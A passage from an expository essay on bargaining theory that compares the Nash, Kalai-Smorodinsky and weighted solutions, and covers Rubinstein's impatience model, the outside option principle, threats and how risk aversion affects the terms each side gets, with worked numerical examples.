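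Nalebuff's side replied that a company that cared so little about money could easily give up 80% of the $5 million. The larger company would then give up $4 million and the smaller one $1 million, about equal losses in utility. Both arguments fit the assumption that a dollar was worth four times as much to the smaller company. If *x* is the larger company's share in millions, equal gains require *x* = 4(5 − *x*), so *x* = 4. Equal losses require 5 − *x* = 4*x*, so *x* = 1.

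Nalebuff sees only one asymmetry between the two principles, which is that disagreement could happen but both sides getting everything could not. This gives gains a firmer starting point than losses, but doesn't show that fairness depends only on gains. The experiments he cites gave mixed results.

The scale-invariant rules avoid the problem by ignoring how much each side cares about money, and divide the $5 million equally. Rachmilevitch suggests that scale invariance can itself be a principle of justice here, under which nobody should get a larger share because the other side's willingness to pay is low, or a smaller share because the other side's is high. This is a good reason to keep scale invariance in commercial disputes even if we could compare the parties' utilities. It is less convincing when one party urgently needs what they are dividing.

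A scale-invariant solution can give different answers when applied to gains and to losses. In Nalebuff's example, Bea and Abe are splitting a serving of broccoli. Bea wants all of it and Abe wants two thirds. The Nash solution gives each of them half. Applying Nash's axioms to what each gives up, instead of what each gains, leaves Bea with two thirds and Abe with one third, so each is a third of a serving short of what they wanted. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives Bea 0.6 of the serving and Abe 0.4, which is 60% of what each wanted. It gives the same answer for gains and losses, because people who get equal fractions of what they wanted also give up equal fractions.

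Nalebuff requires this insensitivity to framing. Combined with a weakened set of Nash's axioms, the requirement allows a range of outcomes between the Kalai-Smorodinsky and relative utilitarian solutions. It favours equal fractions over the standard Nash solution, but not decisively. *On perspective invariance in bargaining* (2026) changes the independence axiom differently and obtains a version of the Nash solution that also gives the same result whether the outcomes are framed as gains or losses.

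Nalebuff also argues more directly for dividing money equally. According to strategy+business' *A kinder, gentler deal*, he holds that the parties should split equally whatever value a deal adds to what they could produce on their own, regardless of which side has more power or needs the deal more. Neither can create that value without the other, so both have the same claim to it. This argument justifies equal dollars without assuming anything about how much either side enjoys them, and it is a better reply to the larger company than an appeal to equal losses. It conflicts with the other half of Treutlein's view, that a fair division may follow differences in power, because one party may be better able to wait for a deal even when both are equally necessary to it.

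## The case for bargaining power, and the role of outside options

A person who can easily wait for a deal usually gets better terms than one who can't, and so does a person with little to lose if the talks fail. The weighted Nash solution represents these differences with one number, the weight *p* on player 1. Whether an arbitrator should consider *p* depends on what it measures, and theorists have derived it from different things.

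### How impatience sets the weights

In *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model*, Rubinstein (1982) considered two players who take turns proposing how to divide a sum of 1. After a refusal, the next offer comes one round later. A payment one round from now is worth a fraction *δ*₁ of the same payment today to player 1, and a fraction *δ*₂ to player 2. The fraction is larger for a more patient player.

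Let *x* be player 1's share when player 1 proposes, and *y* player 1's share when player 2 proposes. Each proposer offers the other just enough to prevent a refusal:

*y* = *δ*₁*x* and 1 − *x* = *δ*₂(1 − *y*).

Substituting the first equation into the second gives

*x* = (1 − *δ*₂) / (1 − *δ*₁*δ*₂).

Rubinstein proved that this is the only possible outcome if the players disregard threats that nobody would want to carry out. They settle in the first round, but how much each would lose by waiting determines the terms.

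Suppose player 1 discounts the future at 5% a year and player 2 at 10%. With one offer a year, player 1 gets 68% of the sum by proposing first and 65% if player 2 does. With monthly offers, the two figures are 66.8% and 66.5%. Over a short round, each player's loss from waiting is roughly proportional to their discount rate, *r*₁ or *r*₂, so as the rounds shrink player 1's share tends to

*r*₂ / (*r*₁ + *r*₂).

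Here that is 10/15, or two thirds.

The same reasoning leads to the weighted Nash solution when the players are not dividing a fixed sum. Let (*u*₁, *u*₂) be the payoffs that player 1 proposes and (*v*₁, *v*₂) those that player 2 proposes, with rounds of length *t*. Player 1 accepts *v*₁ now because it is worth as much as *u*₁ one round later, so *u*₁/*v*₁ = e^(*r*₁*t*). Likewise, *v*₂/*u*₂ = e^(*r*₂*t*). Raising the first ratio to the power 1/*r*₁ and the second to the power 1/*r*₂ makes both equal to e^*t*, and therefore

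*u*₁^(1/*r*₁) × *u*₂^(1/*r*₂) = *v*₁^(1/*r*₁) × *v*₂^(1/*r*₂).

The two proposals have the same weighted product. As the rounds get shorter, both approach the agreement that maximizes this product, as in the model with breakdown. Scaling the powers to add up to 1 gives *p* = *r*₂/(*r*₁ + *r*₂). So in the enlarged problem of Example B, if player 1's discount rate is half of player 2's, player 1 gets 4/3 and player 2 gets 2/3.

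In this model, *p* depends on which utilities are chosen to represent the players' preferences, so it isn't a separate fact about the players. Squaring all of player 1's utilities leaves player 1's preferences over dated payments unchanged, and turns a payment *x* discounted at 5% into *x*² discounted at 10%. Both players now discount at 10%, so their weights are equal, and the ordinary Nash product *x*²(1 − *x*) is again largest when *x* is two thirds. Binmore and colleagues make the general point in their survey *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* that a suitable choice of utilities always turns the weighted outcome into an unweighted one.

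The weight also depends on what puts the players under pressure. If an outside event could end the talks at a rate of *λ* per year, each player's power becomes 1/(*λ* + *r*) instead of 1/*r*. Suppose *λ* is 50% a year and a breakdown leaves both players with nothing. The patient player's share then falls from 67% to 52%, because the shared risk of breakdown matters much more than the difference in their patience.

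Rubinstein's results are more extreme when waiting has a fixed cost. Suppose the players are dividing $100, and each round costs player 1 $1.00 and player 2 $1.01. Player 1, who proposes first, gets the whole $100. If we swap the costs, player 1 gets only $1. Each exchange of offers would move the terms a cent further in favour of the player with the lower cost, until the other player has nothing left to concede. This may correctly predict the outcome of some standoffs, but an arbitrator could hardly defend awarding one side everything because its cost per round is a cent lower.

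### Weights without a model of haggling

Weights also appear if we drop symmetry from Nash's axioms. Driesen (2012), in *The Asymmetric Leximin Solution*, credits the resulting family of rules to Harsanyi and Selten and to Kalai, who also required that both players gain something. The proof resembles that of Nash's theorem. Let *p* be the share that the rule gives player 1 when the players divide a sum of 1 that both value linearly. In any other problem, choose the units so that the agreement with the largest weighted product is (*p*, 1 − *p*). The curve of constant product has a slope of −1 there, so the feasible set lies on or below the line *u*₁ + *u*₂ = 1. The rule selects (*p*, 1 − *p*) in the triangle under that line, and by independence it selects the same point in the smaller set. The rule's division of the sum of 1 therefore determines its choice in every other problem.

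As García Segarra and Ginés Vilar recall in *Weighted Proportional Losses Solution*, Kalai also derived unequal weights from the symmetric Nash solution. Suppose player 1 stands for two people who each get player 1's utility, and player 2 stands for one person. The symmetric Nash solution for the three people maximises *u*₁ × *u*₁ × *u*₂, which gives the weighted solution with *p* equal to two thirds. Adding such copies doesn't change the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, because each copy gets the same fraction of the same ideal gain, so the fractions stay equal.

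An arbitrator has more reason to consider a weight that counts people than one that measures patience. Driesen also observes that a rule which treats the players identically leaves no room for differences in skill, effort or commitment. The mathematics is the same whatever the weights represent, so we can't use a theorem about weighted rules to decide which of these things deserves a larger share.

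### Unequal power with individual monotonicity

The weighted Nash solution violates individual monotonicity in Example A over a wide range of weights, but unequal power is not the cause. Peters and Tijs (1985), in *Characterization of all individually monotonic bargaining solutions*, described every two-person rule that satisfies individual monotonicity, Pareto optimality, scale invariance and the requirement that nobody end up worse off than at the disagreement point. Most of these rules favour one of the players.

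These are the rules described earlier, which follow a rising curve to (1, 1) in the rescaled problem and stop at the boundary. Lotteries between the players' best agreements are always available, so the boundary never falls below the line from (1, 0) to (0, 1), and the curve can start on that line. Its starting point is the division the players get when these lotteries are their only options, so a curve that starts nearer (1, 0) gives player 1 more power.

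*An Asymmetric Kalai-Smorodinsky Solution* (Dubra, 2001) characterised rules that need only a single weight, *p*. They keep the players' fractions of their ideal gains in the ratio *p* to 1 − *p* until one player reaches their ideal payoff, then give the other whatever remains. García Segarra and Ginés Vilar weight the losses instead, so that *p* times the fraction of the ideal gain that player 1 gives up equals (1 − *p*) times the fraction that player 2 gives up. When *p* = 1/2, both rules are the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. The table applies them to Example A with *p* = 2/3.

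| Rule | Example A, before | Example A, after |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted Nash | (0.75, 0.75) | (1, 0.7) |
| Dubra | (0.857, 0.429) | (1, 0.7) |
| García Segarra and Ginés Vilar | (0.8, 0.6) | (0.870, 0.739) |

Under the last two rules, player 2 is weaker both before and after the change but still gains from it. So someone who thinks shares should reflect bargaining power need not accept the loss that Kalai and Smorodinsky objected to, because weights determine how unequal the division is within one problem, while individual monotonicity restricts how the division changes between problems.

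Dubra's characterisation replaces symmetry with a mild form of independence, which applies only when removing agreements lowers both ideal payoffs in the same proportion. According to Driesen, Dubra argues that such a change doesn't affect the balance of power, so the players should settle on the same agreement if it is still available. This is a reasonable answer to the bargaining-chip objection, since neither side has lost more chips than the other. But the rule has its own flaw, which is that tiny changes in the feasible set can make the outcome jump. If the new corner in Example A were at (0.99, 0.7) instead of (1, 0.7), player 2 would get about 0.50 instead of 0.70. García Segarra and Ginés Vilar designed their rule to avoid such jumps.

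### What a player has without a deal

Power can also come from the disagreement payoff. William Thomson, in *Monotonicity of bargaining solutions with respect to the disagreement point* (1987), introduced the requirement that a player not lose when their own disagreement payoff rises and nothing else changes. For two disagreement points *d* and *d*′,

if *d*′ᵢ > *d*ᵢ and *d*′ⱼ = *d*ⱼ, then *F*ᵢ(*S*, *d*′) ≥ *F*ᵢ(*S*, *d*).

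This is *disagreement-point monotonicity*. Livne introduced a strict version in 1989, which requires the player's payoff to rise except in trivial problems. Rachmilevitch calls this a fairness axiom, and his characterisation of the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, described earlier, relies on it.

A numerical example shows how the proof works. Let the feasible set be the hull of (0, 0), (0, 1), (0.5, 0.9) and (1, 0), with disagreement at (0, 0), and suppose a rule selects (0.5, 0.9), as the Nash solution does. Then raise player 2's disagreement payoff to 0.6. Player 2 will no longer accept less than that, so player 1's ideal payoff falls from 1 to 2/3. At (0.5, 0.9), player 1 gets 0.5 out of a possible 2/3 and player 2 gains 0.3 out of a possible 0.4, which is 75% for each. After rescaling, the remaining agreements have the same shape as the original problem in Example A, with the corner on the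 45-degree line. Any rule that satisfies symmetry, scale invariance and Pareto optimality must select that corner, which is (0.5, 0.9) in the old units.

Player 2's payoff would then be 0.9 both before and after a large improvement in their disagreement payoff, which the strict axiom forbids, so the rule can't have selected (0.5, 0.9) initially. A similar construction rules out every agreement except the Kalai-Smorodinsky one, which starts at (0.643, 0.643) and moves to (0.5, 0.9).

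Thomson's weak version is hard to reject for anyone who thinks disagreement payoffs should count at all. The strict version is less obvious. The Nash solution does not move in this example because (0.5, 0.9) is a sharp corner, beyond which player 1 would have to give up a lot for player 2 to gain a little. An arbitrator might reasonably keep the outcome there.

The strict axiom doesn't specifically support the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution either. *Disagreement point axioms and the egalitarian bargaining solution* (2011) combines the axiom with Nash's full independence axiom and other standard requirements, and for two players the result is the egalitarian solution. In the example, equal gains would raise player 2's payoff from 0.643 to 0.933, a larger increase than under the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution.

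Uncertainty about the disagreement point also favours rules that ignore ideal payoffs. *Efficient Solutions to Bargaining Problems with Uncertain Disagreement Points* (Bossert and Peters, 1999) considers players who know what is feasible but not which of two disagreement points will apply. Each player judges a rule cautiously, by the smaller of their two possible gains. If no other pair of agreements may improve this smaller gain for everyone, and only agreements that leave nobody below the disagreement point matter, the rule must follow a fixed rising path from the disagreement point, whatever the feasible set. Under equal gains, the path is a straight line at 45 degrees. A path that leans towards player 1 would represent greater bargaining power for player 1, but like equal gains it requires comparing the players' utilities.

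### Options that a player must leave to use

So far a player's fallback has been a single number, but in practice it often depends on how the talks end and who ends them. For example, a worker who resigns may lose severance pay that a dismissed worker would get. *Bargaining with nonanonymous disagreement* (Kıbrıs and Gürsel Tapkı, 2010) extends Nash's model to cases where the disagreement payoffs depend on who breaks off the negotiations. An outside option raises a related problem, because a player can take it only by giving up on the deal.

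Suppose two equally patient players are dividing 100, which both value linearly. Player 1 has a fallback worth 30, and player 2 has none.

If player 1 receives the 30 while the talks are deadlocked, as a striker might receive strike pay, the 30 is a disagreement payoff. An agreement then adds 70 to the players' combined payoff. All three unweighted rules split this gain equally, so player 1 ends up with 65 and player 2 with 35.

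Now suppose the 30 is an offer from someone else, which player 1 can accept only by leaving. Player 1 might threaten to leave unless player 2 concedes 65, but player 2 can ignore the threat because player 1 gets 50 by staying and only 30 by leaving. They still split 50-50, as they would without the offer.

With a rival offer of 60, however, player 1 really would leave rather than accept 50. Player 2 has to match the offer but has no reason to go above it, because player 1 would no longer gain by leaving.

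| Player 1's fallback | If it is the disagreement payoff | If it is only an exit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 and 50 | 50 and 50 |
| 30 | 65 and 35 | 50 and 50 |
| 60 | 80 and 20 | 60 and 40 |

This is the *outside option principle*. Binmore and colleagues tested it against the conventional treatment in *An outside option experiment*, and it predicted the outcomes well by comparison.

In an intermediate case, player 1 can't choose to leave but would get the 30 if some accident ended the talks. Binmore and colleagues calculate that such a payoff is weighted by *λ*/(*λ* + *r*), where *λ* is again the rate of breakdown and *r* is the player's discount rate, because the player may have to wait for it. If *λ* equals both players' discount rates, the 30 counts as a disagreement payoff of 15, and player 1 gets 57.5. The same 30 can therefore add 15, 7.5 or nothing to player 1's share, depending on when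 and how player 1 could collect it.

The principle fits well with Nash's independence axiom. An exit worth 30 rules out every agreement that gives player 1 less than 30. The Nash solution of (50, 50) is not among them, so independence leaves it unchanged. An exit worth 60 does rule it out, and of the remaining agreements (60, 40) has the largest product of payoffs. Removing the same agreements changes the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution in both cases. With an exit worth 30, the most player 2 can hope for falls from 100 to 70, and giving both players the same fraction of their maximum leaves player 1 with 58.8. With an exit worth 60, player 1 gets 71.4. Under this rule, an exit that player 1 would never use still helps player 1, because it lowers the most player 2 can hope for.

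Whether the principle predicts outcomes correctly depends on details of the procedure. It assumes that players can leave only after hearing and refusing an offer, which gives the other side a last chance to keep them. Binmore and colleagues cite work by Shaked on deals made quickly over the telephone, where a player can hang up as soon as the other refuses. A final offer may then be believable, and many outcomes are possible. They also find it worrying that Harsanyi and Selten reached strikingly different conclusions with another model.

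In *Bargaining Foundations for the Outside Option Principle*, Abreu and Manea study a seller who can deal with either of two buyers. If the good is worth 100 to one buyer and 30 to the other, the principle predicts a price of 50. If the second buyer values it at 60, the predicted price is 60. Abreu and Manea confirm these predictions for patient players whose behaviour doesn't depend on the history of the talks. If behaviour can depend on history, the price can be anything from 50 to 100, and the players may also waste time, or the seller may sell to the buyer who values the good less.

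An arbitrator must still decide how to treat the rival offer of 30. Nalebuff's standard splits only the value that a deal adds to what the parties could produce alone, so by that standard player 1 should get 65 even though the threat to leave isn't credible. The outside option principle describes what player 1 could extract, and an unused offer may matter to fairness even when it provides no leverage. Rachmilevitch's strict axiom supports the same answer if, as he suggests, we read the disagreement payoff as an outside option. But player 1 gives up the 30 by cooperating only if the offer was a real alternative, and a bid that player 1 never considered seems a poor reason to take 15 from player 2.

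### Fair shares or stable shares

In *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining*, Binmore and colleagues say that their theory has "only peripheral relevance" to what a just agreement is. That patient players get more therefore does not show that they should, and anyone who thinks fair shares should depend on bargaining power needs a further argument.

One such argument appeals to contribution. If player 1 did two thirds of the work on a joint project, the arbitrator could recognise it with a weight of two thirds. But contribution and bargaining power often differ. The partner who did most of the work may also need to be paid most urgently, and in Rubinstein's model that partner gets the smaller share. Contribution can therefore justify unequal weights only if the arbitrator sets them by contribution and disregards who could hold out longer.

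A stronger argument is that divisions which ignore power don't last. Tatur (2024), in *On bargaining norms as solutions to cost–minimization problems*, examines this argument by asking which division a society can sustain as a norm at the lowest cost. In his introductory example, two people are making a product worth $1, and before it is finished either could steal it and sell it for 60 cents. To prevent this, the society imposes a penalty on thieves, which might be a sanction or just a bad conscience. A person who expects a share *x* will not steal if the penalty is at least 0.60 − *x*. The person with the smaller share is harder to deter, so a 70–30 split requires a penalty of 30 cents and an even split only 10 cents. If larger penalties cost society more, the even split is the least costly norm.

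Now suppose stealing costs player 2 an extra 5 cents, perhaps because player 2 is less skilled at it. The smallest penalty that can deter both players is then 7.5 cents, with a split of 52.5 cents for player 1 and 47.5 cents for player 2. This norm does favor the more powerful player, but only slightly, and a society that prefers the even split can keep it by raising the penalty back to 10 cents.

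Tatur shows that other ways of deterring people lead to other familiar rules. Suppose player 1 values money linearly and player 2 is risk-averse, with utility equal to the square root of the amount.

| What deters a player from taking more | Cheapest norm | Player 1's share |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed penalty for stealing the unfinished product | Equal money | 50% |
| A fixed chance that cooperation ends and the player gets nothing | Kalai-Smorodinsky | 62% |
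| A chance of this that grows with the amount taken | Nash | 67% |

When the chance of detection is fixed, a player who breaks the norm might as well try to take everything. Each player therefore compares their share with the whole dollar, which is why ideal payoffs matter. The Kalai-Smorodinsky division survives as a norm if the chance of detection is at least 38%, whereas an even split requires at least 50%. When larger grabs are more likely to fail, only small ones tempt players, so only the options close to the norm matter. The choice between the two solutions depends on how a society polices its agreements, which is a more concrete question than whether irrelevant alternatives ought to matter.

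Tatur also identifies every division that takes the fewest resources to enforce under some method. For the two players in the table, the risk-averse player's share can range from 29% to 50%. If both have the same attitude to risk, only the even split qualifies. These results assume both face the same enforcement. If player 2's attempts to take more fail twice as often as player 1's, the last method in the table leads to the weighted Nash solution with *p* equal to two thirds.

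This derivation supports the case for stability but weakens the case for fairness, because player 1 has the larger weight here only by being able to cheat with less risk. A society may have good practical reasons to give such people more, but they are the same reasons it would have for paying off a skilled burglar. The analysis also leaves out how much a violation harms the other player and whether the norm would arise in the first place.

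Rasmusen models bargainers who choose how tough to be, where being tougher makes a breakdown more likely. The player with the larger share loses more from a breakdown and so has less reason to be tough, which pushes the division back towards equality. The split can still be unequal if the players differ in bargaining strength.

Power may have a larger effect when the alternative to agreement is open conflict. Sákovics, with a co-author, proposes that an agreement should reflect how the conflict would turn out, and describes it as the limit of a series of partial agreements. Suppose a fight over any sum would destroy half of it and leave the rest divided two to one in favour of player 1. With 100 at stake, a fight would leave player 1 with 33.3 and player 2 with 16.7. If they split the 50 saved by not fighting equally, player 1 gets 58.3. If they instead agree only on what each would have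 won, then face the same conflict over the remaining 50, and keep repeating this, player 1 ends up with 66.7. Player 1 might therefore reject the equal split of the savings as worse than a series of small settlements, but whether that split is fair depends on whether the power to win a fight should count.

### Rewarding threats

A rule that gives more to players with good disagreement payoffs also gives more to players who can make the other's disagreement payoff worse. When the players can make payments freely, the three unweighted rules all give player 1

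*V*/2 + (*d*₁ − *d*₂)/2,

where *V* is the largest total the players can reach. Only the difference between the disagreement payoffs matters. Suppose again that two people are dividing 100 and would get nothing without a deal. If player 1 finds other work that pays 40 while the talks go on, player 1's share rises from 50 to 70. If player 1 instead finds a way to do 40 worth of damage to player 2, the share also rises to 70. Even if the damage would cost player 1 10 to inflict, player 1 gets 65.

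Nash added this possibility to his theory in 1953. Binmore and colleagues describe a game in which each player first commits to a threat, which they must carry out if the talks fail, and the threats determine the disagreement point. All equilibria of the game lead to the same agreement. They stress that the result is meaningless unless the threats are binding. If player 1 could back out, player 2 would know that nobody would give up 10 to inflict pointless damage, and the threat would be as empty as a threat to leave for 30 when staying brings 50.

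*Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions??*, a post by Diffractor, objects to a rule of this kind called the CoCo value. Under that rule, each player's fallback is the strategy that maximises their own payoff minus the other's. Someone who gains access to an action that another person would pay $1,000 to avoid can then demand $500 for not taking it, so everyone has a reason to invent ways of hurting others. These inventions can shift the division without being used, but developing them is still a waste, and some may get used by mistake.

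Diffractor proposes counting only fallbacks that would be each player's best response if negotiations actually broke down. A player who would hurt the other only to get a better deal then gains nothing from the threat. In the example, damage that reduces player 1's payoff by 10 would no longer count, and the division would return to 50 and 50. A rule for arbitrators can easily include this restriction because their method for dividing the gains stays the same.

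Diffractor admits that the proposal has gaps. There are often many pairs of fallbacks in which each is a best response to the other, and no principled way to choose among them. According to one reply to the post, an agent who can choose a policy in advance may do best to be the kind of agent that carries out its threats, in which case they aren't empty. According to the same reply, players may also have a reason to change their own preferences before the talks so that they genuinely want to hurt the other player. Another suggestion in the replies is to use whatever actually happens when bargaining fails as the fallback, but nobody observes this when the players reach an agreement.

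Inherited advantages would still affect the bargain even if every threat could be excluded. A landowner who can do without a tenant for a year isn't threatening anyone. Keeping the land is the landowner's best response if the talks fail, and it takes away nothing the tenant already had. Yet the landowner may be able to wait only because of an inheritance, and the tenant may discount the future heavily only because the rent is due or the children are hungry. Wealth then improves the landowner's terms twice, through the disagreement payoff and through patience. An arbitrator can remove the effect of patience by giving both sides equal weight. Removing the effect of the disagreement payoff requires a judgement about which holdings each side was entitled to start with, and no axiom about how to divide the gains can settle that.

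## Whether a "better" option can be defined without comparing utilities

Individual monotonicity compares what a player gets before and after a change, so the player's utilities have to mean the same thing both times. They do if new agreements become possible and the player's preferences stay the same, but not if the preferences change. Nash's model does not distinguish the two cases.

### A tariff that falls while utility rises

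The tariff negotiation in Kıbrıs's survey shows how much this matters. The candidate country will charge a tariff *t* on imports from the Union. It becomes more averse to risk, which changes its utility from *t* to √*t*. The Union's utility stays at 1 − *t*, and both get 0 if the negotiation fails.

Before the change, the candidate valued a guaranteed tariff of one half as much as a coin toss between a tariff of 1 and the talks failing. Now the candidate values a guaranteed tariff of one quarter as much as that coin toss, since √0.25 = 0.5.

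If the candidate's utility is *u*, the Union's utility along the boundary rises from 1 − *u* to 1 − *u*², while the ideal point stays at (1, 1). The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution now requires 1 − *t* = √*t*, as does the egalitarian solution, because the ideal payoffs are equal. The Nash solution maximises (1 − *t*)√*t*, which is largest when 1 − *t* = 2*t*.

| Outcome | Candidate's utility | Union's utility | Tariff |
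|---|---|---|---|
| All three rules, before | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky and egalitarian, after | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| Nash, after | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Lowest tariff that individual monotonicity allows, after | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

Here the axiom requires the candidate's utility, √*t*, to be at least 0.5, so the tariff must be at least one quarter. It requires the same of the Union's utility, 1 − *t*, so the tariff can be at most one half. The tariff therefore cannot rise but can fall by as much as half, even though the candidate's possibilities have improved on the graph. The Nash solution stays within both limits, so this isn't one of the cases in which it violates the axiom.

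If the Union becomes equally averse to risk, with a utility of √(1 − *t*), every rule again gives a tariff of one half. Both utilities are then 0.71 instead of 0.5, even though the deal is the same as at the start.

The candidate's utility of 0.62 and its earlier utility of 0.5 come from different preferences, and comparing them is no easier to justify than comparing the utilities of two people. The candidate has lost by either set of preferences, because both rank a tariff of 0.5 above one of 0.38.

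### Why caution costs a bargainer

The example is typical. Kihlstrom, Roth and Schmeidler proved in 1981 that under both the Nash and the Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions, a player does better against a more risk-averse opponent, provided that none of the possible agreements is itself risky. Peters (1992), in *Risk properties*, remarks that almost all bargaining solutions seem to behave this way.

For the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, the result follows from monotonicity. If a player's utility is scaled to 0 for failure and 1 for the best agreement, greater risk aversion raises the utility of everything in between. The feasible set therefore grows while the ideal point stays the same, so by monotonicity the opponent cannot lose. If the players are dividing a fixed amount of something, whatever the opponent gains comes out of the more risk-averse player's share.

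The Nash solution needs a different argument. *Nash bargaining and risk aversion* (Rausser and Simon, 2016) states it in terms of elasticity, the percentage by which a player's utility rises when their share rises by 1%. If one player is replaced by another whose elasticity is higher at the agreement the first would have reached, the replacement gets better terms. The candidate's elasticity is 1 when its utility is *t* and one half when its utility is √*t*. With √*t*, the Nash product becomes *t*^½ × (1 − *t*), which is what the weighted Nash solution would maximise in the original negotiation if the candidate had a weight of one third. An arbitrator who uses the Nash solution therefore treats a cautious candidate like one with less bargaining power.

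Bargainers are hurt mainly by the fear of having no deal. Rausser and Simon show that a player who is more averse than another to nearly every risk can still get better terms against every opponent. In a case like theirs, suppose a third country's utility is 9*t* up to a tariff of 0.1 and (8 + *t*)/9 above that. This country badly wants to join but cares little about the terms. It is risk-neutral among tariffs above 0.1, while the candidate with utility √*t* is risk-averse. Yet against a Union with utility 1 − *t*, both rules give the third country a tariff of only 0.1, while the risk-averse candidate gets 0.33 or 0.38, depending on the rule.

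The result also has exceptions. *Risk Aversion and Nash's Solution for Bargaining Games with Risky Outcomes* (Roth and Rothblum, 1982) considers agreements that might leave a player worse off than disagreement would, as a joint venture can. A more risk-averse player then needs better terms to sign, so risk aversion can help that player. Osborne studies a model where the players try to outlast each other without knowing each other's preferences, and finds that a player's greater risk aversion may hurt the opponent and that a player may want to appear more risk-averse than they are.

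Even where the result holds, it is odd that attitudes to risk should affect a division that involves no risk. Volij and Winter (2002), in *On risk aversion and bargaining outcomes*, point out that these attitudes can also make no difference when the division does involve risk. When two people who enjoy risk divide a dollar, the Nash solution tosses a coin for the whole dollar, however much each of them enjoys risk. One explanation, which they credit to Roth, is that the players face the risk that talks will break down. They reply that Nash's model contains no probability of a breakdown.

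They trace the oddity to expected utility theory, in which the same curve describes a person's attitude to risk and how much an extra dollar matters to them. In Yaari's alternative theory, people value certain sums of money linearly and express caution by giving less weight to favourable chances. If two risk-averse people of this kind divide a dollar, the feasible set is the same triangle however cautious they are, and each gets half. The apparent improvement in the tariff example therefore depends on which theory of choice is used, as well as on the candidate's preferences.

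A bargainer with this kind of improvement would want to hide it. Kıbrıs considers an arbitrator who applies the Nash solution to the utilities the two sides report. If the Union reports 1 − *t*, the candidate gets a tariff of 0.5 by reporting *t* and 0.33 by reporting √*t*. If the Union reports √(1 − *t*), the candidate gets 0.67 and 0.5 from the same two reports. The candidate does better by appearing risk-neutral in both cases. The Union has the same incentive, so both sides report risk neutrality and the tariff is 0.5. A bargainer with better options in the ordinary sense has no reason to hide them from an arbitrator who is supposed to reward them. A binding decision also removes the danger that talks will fail, and it is hard to see why the side that feared this danger more should still get a worse deal.

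### The same graph from different changes

The problem extends to Example A, the main example used against the Nash solution. The change in its numbers could come from a change in player 2's preferences, not from new agreements as is usually assumed. Suppose the players can choose among three agreements: X, which is best for player 2 and worth (0, 1); Y, which is best for player 1 and worth (1, 0); and Z, a compromise worth (0.75, 0.75). No new agreement becomes available, but player 2 comes to dislike Y much less and now values it at 0.7. If players can always lower their own payoffs, this produces the enlarged problem of Example A. The Nash solution moves from Z to Y, and player 2's utility number falls from 0.75 to 0.7.

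Whether player 2 has a complaint depends on how much they now value Z. If they still value it at 0.75, they have lost a compromise they prefer to Y, but if they now value it at 0.6, they prefer Y. The feasible set is the same in both cases because Z lies inside it either way. The complaint against the Nash solution is therefore valid when agreements are added and preferences stay fixed, but we can't tell from the two feasible sets alone whether this happened.

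*Axiomatic Bargaining on Economic Environments with Lotteries* (de Clippel, 2009) applies the same objection to every axiom stated in terms of utilities. De Clippel describes five negotiations that are about very different things but have the same feasible set, the triangle with corners (0, 0), (4, 0) and (0, 4). A rule that uses only utilities has to give the same pair of payoffs in all five, which is (2, 2) under each of the three unweighted rules. Here is what that pair means in three of them.

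- Two people who are neutral towards risk can share up to $4. Each gets $2.
- One person could get up to $16 and the other up to $4, and both are neutral towards risk. If a unit of the first person's utility stands for $4, they toss a coin, and the winner gets their largest prize while the loser gets nothing.
- The same sums are on offer, but the first person is risk-averse, with a utility equal to the square root of the money. The first person can get $4 and the second $2 for certain.

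In another of the five negotiations, the players are dividing four apples and four bananas. In the first negotiation, equal bargaining ability makes $2 each a natural agreement. In the others, the triangle is still symmetric, but the players' situations aren't obviously symmetric in any way. De Clippel thinks nobody has given a direct argument for treating all these cases alike, though doing so could still be right.

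Utilities may leave out information that matters in bargaining. In an example of John Roemer's, which de Clippel also discusses, either one person gets a silver dollar, the other gets a Rolls-Royce, or neither gets anything. Any scale-invariant, symmetric and Pareto optimal rule that uses only utilities gives each prize a probability of one half. Roemer expects the silver dollar to get a much larger probability. De Clippel says that in the first person's place he would let the other have the car. These reactions favour opposite people, but both depend on what the prizes are, which the utilities do not record.

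Scale invariance can also treat a real change as if it were only a change of units. Volij and Winter imagine two people dividing 50 poker chips that are worth a cent each to both. If the chips become worth two cents each to player 2, the division of the chips has to stay the same, because doubling their value has the same effect on the graph as doubling player 2's utility numbers. But scale invariance was justified on the grounds that the choice of utility numbers is arbitrary, and the second cent is a real gain. The even division may still be fair, but that has to be argued from facts about the chips and their value, rather than from the arbitrariness of utility scales.

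### More to divide, with the same preferences

We can avoid these complications by holding preferences fixed and increasing the quantity of goods the players divide. In *Monotonicity properties of bargaining solutions when applied to economics*, Chun and Thomson (1988) asked whether everyone then gains. With two people and a single good, the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions pass this test. The Perles-Maschler solution, which is also scale-invariant, fails it even in this case.

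The reason is simplest for the Nash solution. At the chosen division, giving either player the same small extra amount of the good would raise that player's utility by the same percentage. As long as each extra unit is worth no more than the one before, this percentage falls as a player's share grows. Suppose the supply increases and player 1 ends up with less. Player 1's percentage is then higher than before, so player 2's must be too, which means player 2 also has less. But the two shares add up to more than before, so this can't happen.

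Example A therefore can't arise from an increase in the supply of one good when preferences are of this ordinary kind. If the players are dividing a sum of money and the sum grows, neither loses under either rule, so monotonicity gives an arbitrator no reason to prefer one rule to the other.

With two or more goods, Chun and Thomson found that both rules lose the property. Suppose, for example, that two players have one unit of water to divide. Player 1 has a field, and their utility is the harvest, which equals the smaller of the amounts of water and fertiliser they get. Player 2's utility is the amount of water they get, and they have no use for fertiliser.

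| Fertiliser available | Nash | Kalai-Smorodinsky |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | (0.25, 0.75) | (0.2, 0.8) |
| 1 | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) |

More fertiliser makes water more useful to player 1, and both rules then give player 2 less water. Player 2 loses more under the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. Individual monotonicity permits this loss because player 1's ideal payoff has risen from 0.25 to 1.

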